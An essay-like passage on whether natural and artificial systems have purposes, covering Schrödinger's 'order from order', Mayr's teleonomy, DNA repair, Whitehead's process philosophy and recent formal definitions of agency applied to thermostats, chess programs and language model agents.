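Order from order seems to offer what the sugar lacks, because an existing structure could specify an end before anything reaches it. Schrödinger thought the chromosomes did this for the whole adult body. In 1961 the biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who studied how bacteria switch genes on and off, wrote that the genome contains a "program of protein synthesis and the means of controlling its execution". Nicholson notes that this closely follows Schrödinger, who had called the chromosomes both plan and builder. Jacob later compared the genetic material of an egg to the magnetic tape of a computer.

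Ernst Mayr also proposed a genetic programme in 1961, and later developed the idea into a theory of purpose. In *What Makes Biology Unique*, Mayr (2004) defines a programme as prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. He calls a process teleonomic if an evolved programme directs it, as in migration, courtship and the growth of an embryo. Teleomatic processes, such as the cooling of hot iron, have endpoints but no goals. Mayr thinks it makes no sense to ask what purpose lightning had in striking a particular tree.

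On this account, a migrating bird's goal does not act on it from the future, because the programme is a material thing that exists before the journey begins. The cyberneticists had avoided backward causation by appealing to a present error. Mayr thought feedback only makes behaviour more precise, and that the essential part is a mechanism that starts the behaviour. His programmes need not be rigid. A gosling, for example, inherits a tendency to follow a parent but learns soon after hatching which animal to follow.

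Monod used the related noun "teleonomy" more broadly. He and Jacob had used the adjective in the title of a 1961 paper, "Teleonomic mechanisms in cellular metabolism, growth, and differentiation" (listed in Academia Europaea's *Jacob François*). In *Chance and Necessity* (1970), Monod described all living things as objects with a purpose or project. He said their project was to pass on the information characteristic of their species, and he called any structure or activity that helped "teleonomic". Mayr complained that this made teleonomy the same as adaptation.

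Monod's view easily fits the salmon that dies after spawning, since it has passed on its genes. It also makes copying order the purpose of life, whereas Whitehead, almost to the contrary, looked for the mark of life in novelty. Monod recognised that crystals copy order too, and replied that a crystal's structure contains far less information than an organism's. That is true, but it is not clear why copying more information should make copying a purpose.

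### Two pairs of terms that do not match

Mayr's terms match Schrödinger's for the sugar and the egg, but not in general. The sugar's teleomatic process shows order from disorder, and the egg's teleonomic process shows order from order.

Mayr named gravity and the second law of thermodynamics as the laws that most often govern teleomatic processes, and only the second law is statistical. Schrödinger noted that Max Planck had already drawn much the same distinction as his own, between "dynamical" and "statistical" laws. Schrödinger gave the solar system as an example of order from order, because astronomers can calculate the dates of ancient eclipses from Newton's law of gravity without using statistics. The planets have no programme, so in Mayr's terms their motion is teleomatic, the result of natural law alone.

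Teleonomic processes are therefore at most a small part of what Schrödinger called order from order. An evolved programme distinguishes them from the rest, so the case for purpose depends on whether such a programme supplies a goal.

### Problems with the programme account

Mayr's definition is circular if we use it to explain what a goal is. He defines goal-directed processes in living things by their programmes, but he defines a programme as something that leads to a goal. To decide whether a stored structure is a programme, we would already need to know whether the process it controls has a goal.

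The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that by Mayr's reasoning a released stone is programmed to fall, since we can predict that it will. Mayr replied that a stone that falls in the mountains and kills someone would then have been programmed to kill. This reply is not convincing, because Engels could say that the stone was programmed only to fall, just as a migrating bird that hits a lighthouse was programmed only to migrate.

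Mayr's better answer is that programmes are highly specific, whereas every lump of uranium decays by the same law. The same four chemical letters of DNA help to make a hen or a beetle, depending on their order. Kauffman (2020), in *Answering Schrödinger's "What Is Life?"*, similarly argues that a structure carries information only if it could have been arranged differently. He compares such a structure to a miniature golf course where moving the timbers changes the ball's path. But the ball in the bowl also meets this requirement, because the bowl could have had a different shape.

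Crystals can even inherit a feature that could have been different. Sodium chlorate forms two kinds of crystal that are mirror images of each other, and a still solution usually produces both in similar numbers. In 1990 Dilip Kondepudi and two colleagues found that when they stirred the solution, nearly all the crystals in a batch were of the same kind, because fragments of the first crystal had started the growth of the others. This is order from order, but few people would say that the later crystals aimed to resemble the first.

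Mayr once counted loaded dice as teleonomic because someone had fixed them to produce a particular result. He later decided that human artefacts are only analogous to teleonomic things, which require a genetic programme. Yet he also wrote that a programme's origin is irrelevant to its definition. If so, a thermostat could also have a programme, and would differ from an organism only because its programme did not evolve. Natural selection would then be what distinguishes goals from mere endpoints. Mayr's account would become a selected-effect theory and have the same difficulty with a cell that formed by chance.

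### Steps, routes and ends

A stored plan can also specify the steps of a process without specifying a goal. The pins on the cylinder of a musical box determine every note, but if a pin breaks, nothing in the box makes up for the missing note.

In 1938 the biologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to her nest. She hooks her bill over the egg and draws it toward her, moving her bill from side to side to keep the egg from slipping away. If an experimenter removes the egg partway through, the sideways corrections stop, but she keeps drawing her bill back to the nest. The pull is a fixed sequence that continues even when it can't achieve anything. We say it is for retrieving eggs because that is what it usually accomplishes, and we could not learn this from the movement alone.

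Ball objects that agents have goals but no prescribed route to them. Like McShea and Babcock, he thinks a fixed list of instructions would be too fragile, whereas living things improvise. He cites the embryologist Gerhard Fankhauser, who in the 1940s studied amphibian embryos whose extra chromosomes made their cells larger. The duct from which the kidney develops still formed a tube despite the larger cells. A plan that listed the position of each normal cell could not have produced this result.

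Mayr could reply that a programme need not be a fixed sequence. He accepted that development has to cope with disturbances, and a chess programme does not list its moves in advance. But Ball also objects that a programme in this broad sense means only that organisms have goals and some means of reaching them. The broad sense therefore explains very little, although Mayr's account would be wrong about many organisms if a programme had to be a fixed sequence.

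A more exact description of how genes produce reliable ends does not need a stored end at all. Suppose a cell has two genes, and the protein from each suppresses the other. If x and y are the amounts of the two proteins, a simple model is

dx/dt = 2.5/(1 + y²) − x

dy/dt = 2.5/(1 + x²) − y

The cell makes less of each protein when there is more of the other, and each protein breaks down at a rate proportional to its amount. The model has two stable states: x = 2 with y = 0.5, and x = 0.5 with y = 2. A cell that starts with more of the first protein than the second ends in the first state. If something then lowers x from 2 to 1.5, x rises back to 2. In 2000, bioengineers built a switch of this kind into *E. coli*.

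The DNA determines the two proteins and how they interact, but it has no separate record of either end state. The states follow from the interactions, much as the ball's resting place follows from the shape of the bowl. Ball describes the cell types of an embryo as stable states of much larger networks of genes. He considers it an open question how far these states are due to natural selection and how far they are due to physics.

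### What keeps a gene the same

Schrödinger wrote of the chromosomes that "existing order displays the power of maintaining itself". If a gene maintained itself, it might have a purpose of its own. He suspected that the idea of self-maintaining order was circular, since it seems plausible partly because we already know how organisms and societies behave. Modern biochemistry gives a stronger reason to doubt that genes maintain themselves.

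Heat motion continually damages DNA. The biochemist Tomas Lindahl estimated that a mammalian cell loses up to about 10,000 purines a day. Purines are the larger of the two types of chemical letter in DNA, and every pair of letters contains one. A human cell has about 6 billion pairs, so at this rate a given purine lasts about 1,600 years on average. But without repair, a gene of 1,000 pairs would lose a purine about every 20 months. The Habsburg lip lasted for centuries because cells kept replacing the missing letters.

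Schrödinger did have evidence for his energy barriers. His formula predicts that warming a fly by 10 °C makes a stable gene mutate more often by a larger factor than an unstable one:

| Height of barrier | Waiting time after warming from 300 K, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| 30 kT | 37 per cent |
| 60 kT | 14 per cent |

Experiments on fruit flies showed the predicted difference. But the experimenters could count only the mutations that the flies' cells had failed to repair, so their results did not show how stable the molecule would be by itself.

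The barriers also do not explain why a new copy of a gene matches the old one. An enzyme called DNA polymerase builds each new strand by pairing letters with those on an old strand. It usually proofreads by removing a wrong letter before adding the next. Other proteins then scan the DNA for remaining mismatched pairs. The table gives rounded textbook figures for *E. coli*, whose chromosome has about 4.6 million pairs.

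| Stage | Errors per letter copied | Errors left in one copy of the chromosome |
|---|---|---|
| First choice of letter | 1 in 100,000 | 46 |
| After proofreading | 1 in 10 million | about 0.5 |
| After mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | about 0.0005, or one error in 2,000 copies |

Strains of *E. coli* that lack mismatch repair mutate roughly a hundred times as often as normal strains, even though their DNA has the same chemical bonds. This strongly supports Nicholson's claim that the whole cell keeps genes stable.

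Such accuracy requires energy. Suppose that a wrong letter binds less strongly than the right one, and that the difference in energy is Δ. If an enzyme relied only on this difference, at equilibrium its share of errors would be about

e^(−Δ/kT)

For a difference of 4.6 kT, this share is 1 in 100. A second check of the same kind can reduce it to 1 in 10,000, but only if letters cannot easily move backward and bypass one of the checks. The physicist John Hopfield explained in 1974 that a cell can prevent this by using energy between the two checks.

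Copying both strands of the *E. coli* chromosome means attaching about 9.2 million letters. Each uses two high-energy phosphate bonds, the cell's usual unit of energy, for a total of about 18 million bonds. Proofreading uses more because the enzyme also removes some correct letters. If it removes one in ten, roughly what test-tube measurements suggest, replacing them takes another 1.8 million bonds, only about one part in 5,000 of the 10 billion or so that a bacterium needs to build a new cell. Mismatch repair takes a lot of energy per error, since it may replace a thousand letters to correct one, but few errors reach that stage.

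Copying genes therefore depends on a steady supply of energy. A clock would keep its shape at absolute zero, but a cell could not copy or repair its DNA. Schrödinger's comparison fits the strength of the bonds within each strand well, but not the accuracy of inheritance over many generations.

Error correction looks goal-directed because it returns the new strand to a definite state after a mistake. It uses the old strand, which *E. coli* marks with methyl groups, as the standard. But if the old strand contains a harmful mutation, the repair proteins make the new strand match it. They preserve order whether or not it is good for the cell, so the benefit must come from something other than accurate copying.

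### Seven cases compared

The table applies Schrödinger's distinction and the other proposed marks of a goal to the cases from physics, engineering and biology.

| Case | Source of order | Persistence and plasticity | Stored specification | Self-maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar in water | Order from disorder | Yes | None | No |
| Ball in a bowl | Mainly order from order, through the rigid bowl; friction is statistical | Yes | None, unless the bowl's shape counts | No |
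| Growing crystal | Both: molecules arrive at random and join an existing pattern | Yes, while the solution supplies material; a broken corner can regrow | A repeating pattern, but no final form | No |
| Clock | Order from order | No; a slow clock stays wrong | The steps, but no end | No |
| Candle flame | Self-organisation | Partly; it recovers from a draught | None | Partly, though people dispute this |
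| Thermostat | Order from order | Yes, within limits | The position of the dial | No |
| Bacterium | Both, along with self-organisation | Yes | DNA specifies the machinery, but no destination | Yes |

Schrödinger's distinction sorts explanations of order, but it does not by itself separate things that have goals from things that do not. We cannot predict a thing's other properties from the source of its order. The clock and the thermostat both show order from order, but only the thermostat corrects its errors. The sugar and the ball get their order from different sources, yet both return to their end states and neither maintains itself.

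The other three properties apply to different cases. Even the sugar shows persistence and plasticity. The thermostat meets the requirement of a stored end better than the bacterium does, unless we follow Mayr in requiring an evolved programme. The bacterium maintains itself, and perhaps the flame does too. But the bacterium does not maintain itself by inherited structure alone, so its claim to a purpose cannot rest only on order from order.

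## Whitehead's view that purpose runs through nature

Mayr, Deacon and the supporters of the organisational account begin with purposeless matter and try to explain how purpose arose from it. Alfred North Whitehead thought this was the wrong place to begin. He was an English mathematician who wrote *Principia Mathematica* with Bertrand Russell and turned to philosophy late in his career. *The Cosmological Context of the Origin of Life* (Segall and Damer, 2024) quotes his description of the "scientific materialism" he rejected, which treats matter as "senseless, valueless, purposeless". In Whitehead's system, every elementary event in nature has a purpose.

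### Whitehead's terms

Whitehead, in *Process and Reality* (1929), argues that the world ultimately consists of brief events, which he calls actual occasions, rather than lasting pieces of matter. An occasion takes shape, reaches a definite form and then ends. A moment of a person's experience is an actual occasion, and so is "the most trivial puff of existence in far-off empty space". Whitehead thought occasions differ greatly in importance but work on the same principles. He drew partly on the psychologist William James for the idea that experience comes in separate drops. According to *An Introduction to Whitehead's Philosophy*, Whitehead suggested that a person may have between four and ten such occasions a second.

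An occasion forms by taking account of other things, and Whitehead calls each such act a prehension. A physical prehension takes account of an earlier occasion, while a conceptual prehension takes account of a possibility, such as a shade of green considered apart from any green thing. Whitehead notes in *Process and Reality* that neither kind has to be conscious.

Every occasion has a physical pole, which inherits from the past, and a mental pole, which responds to possibilities. The occasion's subjective aim is the goal that guides it as it combines the two into a single experience.

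A society is a group of occasions that share some character because later members inherit it from earlier ones. Molecules, crystals and living cells are all societies. On this view, a molecule lasts because successive sets of events repeat the same pattern.

In *Whitehead's Metaphysical System*, Lowe gives several reasons why Whitehead made moments of experience his basic units. One was that he did not want value to belong only to superior beings. Another was that he regarded an immediate experience as a complete fact, and everything else as an abstraction by comparison.

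### One occasion from beginning to end

Whitehead observed that we finish a sentence because we have begun it, even if it expresses a new thought. Suppose a woman is halfway through telling a friend about her garden. The table compares one occasion of her experience, lasting perhaps a fifth of a second, with an occasion in a stone.

| Stage | In the woman's experience | In the stone |
|---|---|---|
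| Inheritance | The words she has just said, her mood and the state of her body | The pattern of activity of a moment earlier |
| Possibilities | Several ways to go on, including a phrase she has never used | The same pattern again |
| Selection | Her aim favours one way and excludes the others | The aim conforms to what is already there |
| Result | A definite experience of saying the next word | The same pattern, repeated |
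| Afterwards | Her next moment inherits this one | The next occasions inherit the pattern |

The new phrase is an example of what Whitehead calls conceptual reversion, in which an occasion considers a possibility that partly differs from what it inherited. *Contextual Index*, which collects passages from his book, quotes his rule that the subjective aim determines how the new possibility differs.

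In *Modes of Thought* (1938), Whitehead says that an occasion enjoys its aim at the future now, so the future does not have to act on the present. His account still needs a source for the aim, and he thought that God gives each occasion an initial one, which influences the outcome without fixing it. Anyone who wants Whitehead's universal purpose without God has to find another source.

### Stones, cells and consciousness

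Whitehead described a stone as "a group of many actual occasions", and thought that the occasions have subjective aims but the stone itself has no purpose. The biologist Charles Birch, who defends a version of Whitehead's view, similarly limits his claim to "individual entities from protons to people" (Birch, in *Purpose in Nature*). The ball in the bowl is also a group of occasions, so its return to the bottom is not evidence of an aim. Whitehead's view therefore does not support McShea and Babcock's claim that the ball itself is slightly goal-directed.

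Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Biology* gives a bacterium's movement to find food as an example of goal-directed action, which it explains by the aims in every occasion. But an occasion lasts only an instant and a search for food can last minutes, so something has to carry the aim from one occasion to the next. Whitehead thought that a connected series of occasions, which he called a "living person", does this in people and other higher animals. He saw no grounds for supposing that single cells have one, and wrote that a cell "gives no evidence whatever of a single unified mentality". He did conjecture, "though without much evidence", that the living occasions in even the simplest organism conform to one another faintly. On his account, then, a bacterium may contain many momentary aims without having the single aim of reaching food.

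Having an aim does not imply consciousness either. Whitehead, in *The Function of Reason* (1929), describes the lowest form of mental experience as a "blind urge" toward some form of experience. He thought that in most of nature this urge merely conforms to what already exists. The embryologist C. H. Waddington, in *Whitehead and Modern Science*, was fairly certain that Whitehead did not think every stick and stone had a stream of consciousness like ours.

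Like primitive purpose, such an aim requires no thought or intention. But it involves feeling, which the theories that attribute goals to thermostats and self-maintaining cells do not require. Whitehead used "feeling" unusually broadly, though, and it is hard to tell how much of the ordinary meaning remains when he applies the word to an event in empty space.

### The argument from continuity

Whitehead divided nature roughly into six types of occurrence: human beings, other animals, plants, single cells, large inorganic objects, and the minute events that physicists study. He thought that these types shade into one another, and that there is "no absolute gap" between living and non-living societies. We can turn this into an argument for universal purpose:

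1. People have purposes.
2. No sharp boundary separates people from the simplest physical events.
3. If some things in nature had no purpose at all, there would be a sharp boundary where purpose began.
4. Therefore everything in nature has some purpose, or contains things that do.

The third premise is the weak one, because a property can fade out gradually and still be completely absent further along. There is no exact moment when a child becomes able to read, but a newborn cannot read at all. McShea and Babcock also see a gradual change from physics to life, but they explain it by outside fields, without inner aims.

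Birch replies that mind is different. He quotes the geneticist Sewall Wright, who found the emergence of even the simplest mind from no mind "utterly incomprehensible". Birch concludes that we should draw no line between people, cells, molecules and protons. He is now claiming that ingredients without minds could never produce a mind, however they were arranged. This argument no longer depends on vague boundaries, since it would apply even if mind had appeared suddenly.

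Whether the reply works for purpose depends on what purpose is. If purpose is the correction of error, we understand well how it can arise from parts that lack it, because an engineer can build a thermostat from metal and wire. If purpose essentially involves feeling, Wright's difficulty is more serious, because describing moving parts does not obviously explain why anything feels. But the argument then depends on the premise that a bacterium's purposes involve feeling, which the absence of a sharp line does not show.

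Attributing mind to all of nature also leaves a related problem unsolved. A human body contains vast numbers of cells, each a centre of life on Whitehead's view, yet a person has one experience. He recognised the problem and wrote that "what needs to be explained" is "unifying control". He answered that the brain's organisation allows one occasion of experience at a time to draw together what the rest of the body provides. Someone who can't understand how mind could arise from what has no mind may find it almost as hard to see how small minds could combine into a larger one.

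### The scientist who denies purpose

In *The Function of Reason*, Whitehead discussed physiologists who explained animal bodies without reference to purpose. He wrote that some had patiently designed experiments to support their belief that purposes do not move animals. He thought "scientists animated by the purpose of proving that they are purposeless" would make an interesting subject for study.

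The remark depends on a serious argument that purposes affect bodies. A scientist designs an experiment for a purpose and moves their hands to carry it out. Those movements are physiological events, so at least some physiological events happen because of a purpose, and a physiology that ignores purpose leaves out something real. Whitehead also gave the example of the battleship *Utah*, which was carrying the President-elect of the United States around South America. If purposes had no effect on bodies, the shipbuilders' work would have been no more directed than the rolling of pebbles on a beach.

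This is a good argument against anyone who denies that people act for purposes, but it does not show that bacteria or electrons do. A scientist can try to prove that bacteria have no purposes without contradicting herself, because she is not denying that she has purposes.

Whitehead answered by asking why we should explain later forms of life by analogy with earlier ones and not the other way round. In *Reflections on "The Function of Reason" (1929) by Alfred North Whitehead* (2013), an essay on Footnotes2Plato, the philosopher Matthew Segall goes further, arguing that conscious reason could never have appeared in scientists if an unconscious form of it were not already present in every cosmic process. But this is Wright's claim applied to reason, and the scientist's behaviour does not support it.

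In *Whitehead's Philosophy and Some General Notions of Physics and Biology*, Griffin says that people believe both that matter is a mechanism and that human beings and the higher animals determine their own actions. Following Whitehead, he calls this combination inconsistent. It is inconsistent if a mechanism cannot have purposes, but many philosophers hold that it can. They think a purpose is a physical state of the brain that represents an end and helps to bring it about. On their view, a scientist really has a purpose even though physical laws govern every movement of her hands.

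Whitehead accepted that nobody had observed a reaction in an animal body that broke the laws of physics or chemistry. He argued that these laws might nevertheless leave room for something more, since the conservation of energy does not determine exactly what a body will do. He was right about that law. Suppose that a steel ball moving at 2 metres per second strikes an identical ball at rest on a straight track, and that no energy is lost as heat. If v₁ and v₂ are the speeds afterwards, conservation of energy requires only

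v₁² + v₂² = 4

which has infinitely many solutions. But conservation of momentum also requires

v₁ + v₂ = 2

and the two equations together leave one possible collision, in which the first ball stops and the second moves off at 2 metres per second. To make room for purpose, Whitehead would have to show that all the laws of physics together leave the outcome open. Quantum theory does leave some individual events open, but it fixes their probabilities, and an aim that changed those probabilities would conflict with it.

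### The argument from rising complexity

Whitehead also thought that evolution poses a problem for any purely physical explanation of life. "The art of persistence is to be dead," he wrote. A rock may last for 800 million years, a tree for about a thousand and a dog for about twelve. If survival were all that mattered, he argued, complex organisms would never have appeared, because they are much worse at it than the rocks around them. He combined this with a claim about the whole universe:

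1. The physical universe is running down, and has been doing so for a finite time.
2. It nevertheless contains stars, atoms and increasingly complex organisms, so something must have built them up.
3. Neither physical law nor the struggle for survival explains this upward trend.
4. In animals, we can observe purpose producing such a trend.
5. Therefore a faint and widespread form of purpose probably produces it in the rest of nature.

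Even if the first four statements were true, the fifth would be an argument from analogy and could not be certain. The third is the most doubtful. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants than its rivals, and dogs and rocks are not rivals. A short life is no obstacle to leaving descendants. If an organism lives for only a day but leaves two offspring, and they do the same, it will have about a billion living descendants after 30 days, while the rock will still be a single rock. Life also does better than Whitehead's rock if we measure the persistence of a line of descent, since organisms have reproduced without a break for more than 3 billion years.

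The most complex organisms can become more complex over time even if selection does not favour complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed out that the first organisms could hardly have been simpler. If their descendants became simpler or more complex at random, a few would become very complex while most stayed simple, and bacteria are still extremely numerous. Whitehead himself wrote that examples of the upward trend are only "a sprinkling of exceptional cases".

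The running down of the universe does not prevent any of this. Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvin, and the earth sends nearly all the energy back into space as infrared radiation at an average of about 255 kelvin. For the same amount of energy, the entropy of radiation is inversely proportional to its temperature, so the outgoing radiation carries

5,800 ÷ 255 ≈ 23

times as much entropy as the incoming light. That leaves ample room for organisms to become more ordered. Stars also form without any counter-agency, because gravity pulls gas together and the gas releases heat as it collapses.

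Two parts of Whitehead's puzzle remain unexplained. Selection requires reproduction, so it cannot explain how the first reproducing things arose, and physicists still do not know why the universe began with such low entropy. But these gaps in physics and chemistry are not evidence of purpose.

Birch replies that an urge to live is more fundamental than the survival of the fittest, since without it there would be no survival. He adds that animals help to determine what selection favours. When some British great tits learned to open milk bottles, for example, others copied them and the habit spread. Behaviour can indeed influence evolution, but selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Birch would have to show that these cannot occur without an urge to live, and an example from great tits cannot show this for the first cells, which were much simpler.

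### Inheritance and novelty

Schrödinger was impressed by how reliably organisms repeat themselves, which he explained by "order from order". Whitehead instead identified life by responses that are not repetitions. In *Process and Reality*, he wrote that an organism is alive when its reactions are to some extent "inexplicable by any tradition of pure physical inheritance".

Whitehead used "inheritance" to mean everything an occasion receives from earlier ones, not just heredity. A stone inherits its hardness from one moment to the next, just as a child inherits the shape of its lip from its parents. Organisms therefore share endurance with stones. Schrödinger's puzzle was how a gene lasts for centuries. For Whitehead, a soul that merely carried its character forward would be "no more original than a stone". He thought God's purpose is to bring about intense experience, not to preserve anything.

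Whitehead's view partly overlaps with Schrödinger's. Whitehead accepted that a living cell depends on molecules that behave in an inorganic way, and a gene could be one of these molecules. He also wrote that organisms live by breaking down complex structures from outside, which he called "robbery", and this is close to Schrödinger's account of food. But he conjectured that life itself lies in the apparently empty space between a cell's molecules, where original responses could occur.

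Whitehead's criterion for life, originality of response, is difficult to apply to a bacterium. When *E. coli* meets more attractant, its run lasts longer because of receptors and proteins it inherited. Its direction after a tumble is new, since the cell's past doesn't exactly determine it, but random molecular motion is enough to explain that. Whitehead would need a way to tell an original response from a chance one. He could say that an aim guides the original response, but an observer has no independent way to detect such an aim.

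### What the view predicts

Critics object that if every event has an aim, citing an aim doesn't explain any particular event. Whitehead's account of inorganic nature makes this objection hard to avoid, because he wrote in *Modes of Thought* that any flashes of mentality there are "inoperative so far as our powers of discernment are concerned". His theory therefore makes the same prediction as the diffusion equation about how sugar spreads through water.

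Whitehead came closer to a testable prediction about living things when he claimed in *Process and Reality* that molecules in an animal's body show "peculiarities of behaviour" not found outside it, because living occasions disturb the usual statistical balance. If he meant that these molecules depart from ordinary chemistry, later biochemistry counts against him, since enzymes taken out of cells can copy DNA and break down sugar in a test tube. If he meant only that a molecule acts differently in different surroundings, chemists would expect the same.

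A supporter can reply that Whitehead was not offering a rival to physics. He thought scientists were right to leave purposes out of their methods and wrong only to conclude that there are none. He tested a philosophical system by whether it makes coherent sense of all experience, including the experience of acting for an end. That is a reasonable aim for philosophy, but if the view fits every possible laboratory result, no such result can support it. According to the Whitehead Encyclopedia, biologists regard ideas of this kind as untestable, and Whitehead has had limited influence on their subject.

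Whitehead's best-known follower in biology was Waddington, who wrote that he had paid more attention to Whitehead than to the textbooks for his examinations. In the 1930s Waddington discussed these ideas with the biologists Joseph Woodger and Joseph Needham in the Theoretical Biology Club. He recalled that when he began his research, embryologists explained the growth of nerve tissue by its "potency" to become nerve, an explanation he considered empty. Whitehead's teaching that every event brings together many influences encouraged Waddington to suppose that large numbers of genes act together to make one cell a nerve cell and another a muscle cell.

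Whitehead's emphasis on process also led him to think that an embryo keeps a course of change stable, and not a fixed state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an embryo normally grows by 1 millimetre a day, and that an injury on day 10 leaves it 2 millimetres shorter than the usual 10. If the gap after t days is

2e^(−t/2)

millimetres, the embryo will be about 13.7 millimetres long on day 14, close to the usual 14. A system that restored its earlier state would have gone back to 10 millimetres. Waddington called a stable course of this kind a chreod, and he called the whole set of courses open to an egg its epigenetic landscape. He pictured the landscape as a slope with branching valleys and a ball rolling down them.

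These ideas describe persistence in development without requiring genes or cells to have inner aims. Waddington called "subjective aim" and "feelings" "very dangerous terms", and found it hard to decide how far Whitehead was justified in using them. He preferred to compare an aim to an instruction in a computer programme, which makes something happen as well as describing it. He also noted that Bertalanffy's systems theory and Wiener's cybernetics had introduced networks of interacting causes into science, so biologists could learn to think this way without reading Whitehead. W. H. Thorpe, who studied birdsong, told him that Whitehead's thought had helped little with his own research.

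## Defining agency in artificial systems

Waddington compared an aim to an instruction in a computer programme. Computers carry out such instructions all the time, so we can ask whether they have aims too. The answers that people give about balls and bacteria each lead to a definition of agency for machines. Three machines show how far these definitions disagree:

- a thermostat
- a chess programme that looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach and plays the move with the best score
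- a language model agent

A language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers call it an agent when other software lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and adds the results to the text it reads before its next step. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), such systems can now call tools, revise their plans, check their progress and continue until a task seems complete. But most still start only in response to an outside trigger, such as a user's request or a schedule.

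### Systems that move toward a target

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) stays close to the tests of persistence and plasticity. An optimising system, on this definition, tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a programme that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly correcting a guess, x. With a larger step than Flint uses, the rule is

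new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from a guess of 1, the programme next produces 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41, approaching the correct value of about 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.8 while the programme is running, the next two guesses are 1.35 and 1.40, and the final answer is the same. Most software would give a wrong answer or crash after such interference.

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system too, though a weak one. Adding a robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom would make the system stronger, because the robot could lift the ball over a barrier.

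The definition applies to a whole system, without dividing it into an agent and its surroundings. A thermostat, its heater and the room qualify as one system. So do a strong chess programme and the board, since the programme reaches winning positions from many openings whatever a weaker opponent does. A language model agent and the software it is repairing may also qualify, if the agent still gets the software to work after someone deletes a file.

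All three machines can pass this test, but the ball passes it too. Flint also asks how easily a small change can give a system a new target. Changing the ball's target requires reshaping the valley, whereas turning the dial is enough for a thermostat and changing a few words is enough for a language model agent. This separates the machines from the ball, but it doesn't show that their targets are their own, since people want tools to be easy to redirect.

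### Acting differently when the consequences change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It reaches the square it chooses 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips into the other one. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

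0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is only 0.3. Now suppose that an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and lets the mouse find this out. A mouse that was after the cheese will switch to the left. One that keeps going right was succeeding by accident.

A thermostat by itself fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to most systems that learn by trial and error for rewards. The finished system no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different one in a different environment.

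Simple agents often seem to get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This view is similar to selected-effect theories about organisms. Training keeps the settings that earned rewards, much as natural selection kept the bacteria that found food.

A chess programme that looks ahead using a stored list of rules will find different moves if we change the rule for knights, but one that has only learned a fixed response to each position will keep playing by the old rule. A language model agent can sometimes adapt without retraining. If we tell it that the "delete" command now only hides files, it may change its plan in the middle of the task. An agent that does this passes the test that the thermostat fails, although it may not adapt to other changes.

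### Goal-directedness in bits

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They calculate how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. We cannot infer a system's competence from its goal alone, so they consider every possible level of success. For each level, they use the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything else.

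Take one choice between two actions, only one of which brings a reward. If the system takes the rewarded action with probability q, its score in bits is

G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A system that always takes the rewarded action scores 1 bit, because the goal predicts its choice perfectly. One that takes it 80 per cent of the time scores

1 + 0.8 × (−0.32) + 0.2 × (−2.32) ≈ 0.28

and one that chooses at random scores zero. A system that always avoids the reward also scores 1 bit, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the reward. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

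Scores add up over successive decisions, which has odd results when we compare machines. A thermostat that makes the right choice between on and off every minute can score 1,440 bits in a day. A chess programme that finds the single best of 30 moves, 40 times in a game, can score at most

40 × log₂ 30 ≈ 196

bits. This does not make the thermostat seven times as goal-directed. The score measures how much evidence there is that the behaviour is not random, and a thermostat that runs all day supplies a lot of it.

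The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the score of the best behaviour fell, because more behaviours would have succeeded.

### The ball again

The analyst must choose which variable counts as a decision before calculating a score. Suppose a ball is in a bowl, and we call the direction it rolls its decision and getting closer to the bottom its reward. Whether it is released on the left or the right, the ball always rolls toward the bottom, so it scores 1 bit, the same as a mouse that always finds its cheese. The formula cannot exclude the ball, so the analyst has to exclude it beforehand by not counting its direction as a decision.

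The test that Kenton and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. If someone reshapes the bowl so that its lowest point moves, the ball will roll a different way. An analyst who treats the bowl's shape only as determining where the ball ends up will conclude that the ball has adapted, but that explanation is unnecessary if the analyst also treats the slope as what pushes the ball. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the test requires people to label such variables by hand.

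They admit that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. They warn against scoring a language model by the text it produces, because any fixed pattern of output gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing exactly that output. It would be more useful to score the model by its effects on something else, such as whether the software it is repairing passes its tests. Even then, a low score may only mean that the analyst has not thought of the right goal.

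### Does agency depend on the frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that, under any definition, whether a system is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary, what we count as the source of its actions, which goals we treat as meaningful and which changes we count as adapting. They call these four choices together a reference frame.

The main example is a thermostat, whose boundary we could draw in several places. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A system's behaviour cannot rule out such goals. Nor can it show that the system has any preference at all, since a system that is indifferent between all outcomes may do anything. Whether a system adapts also depends on how we describe it. A rule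 that gives different outputs for different inputs looks adaptive if we watch the outputs, but fixed if we look at the rule.

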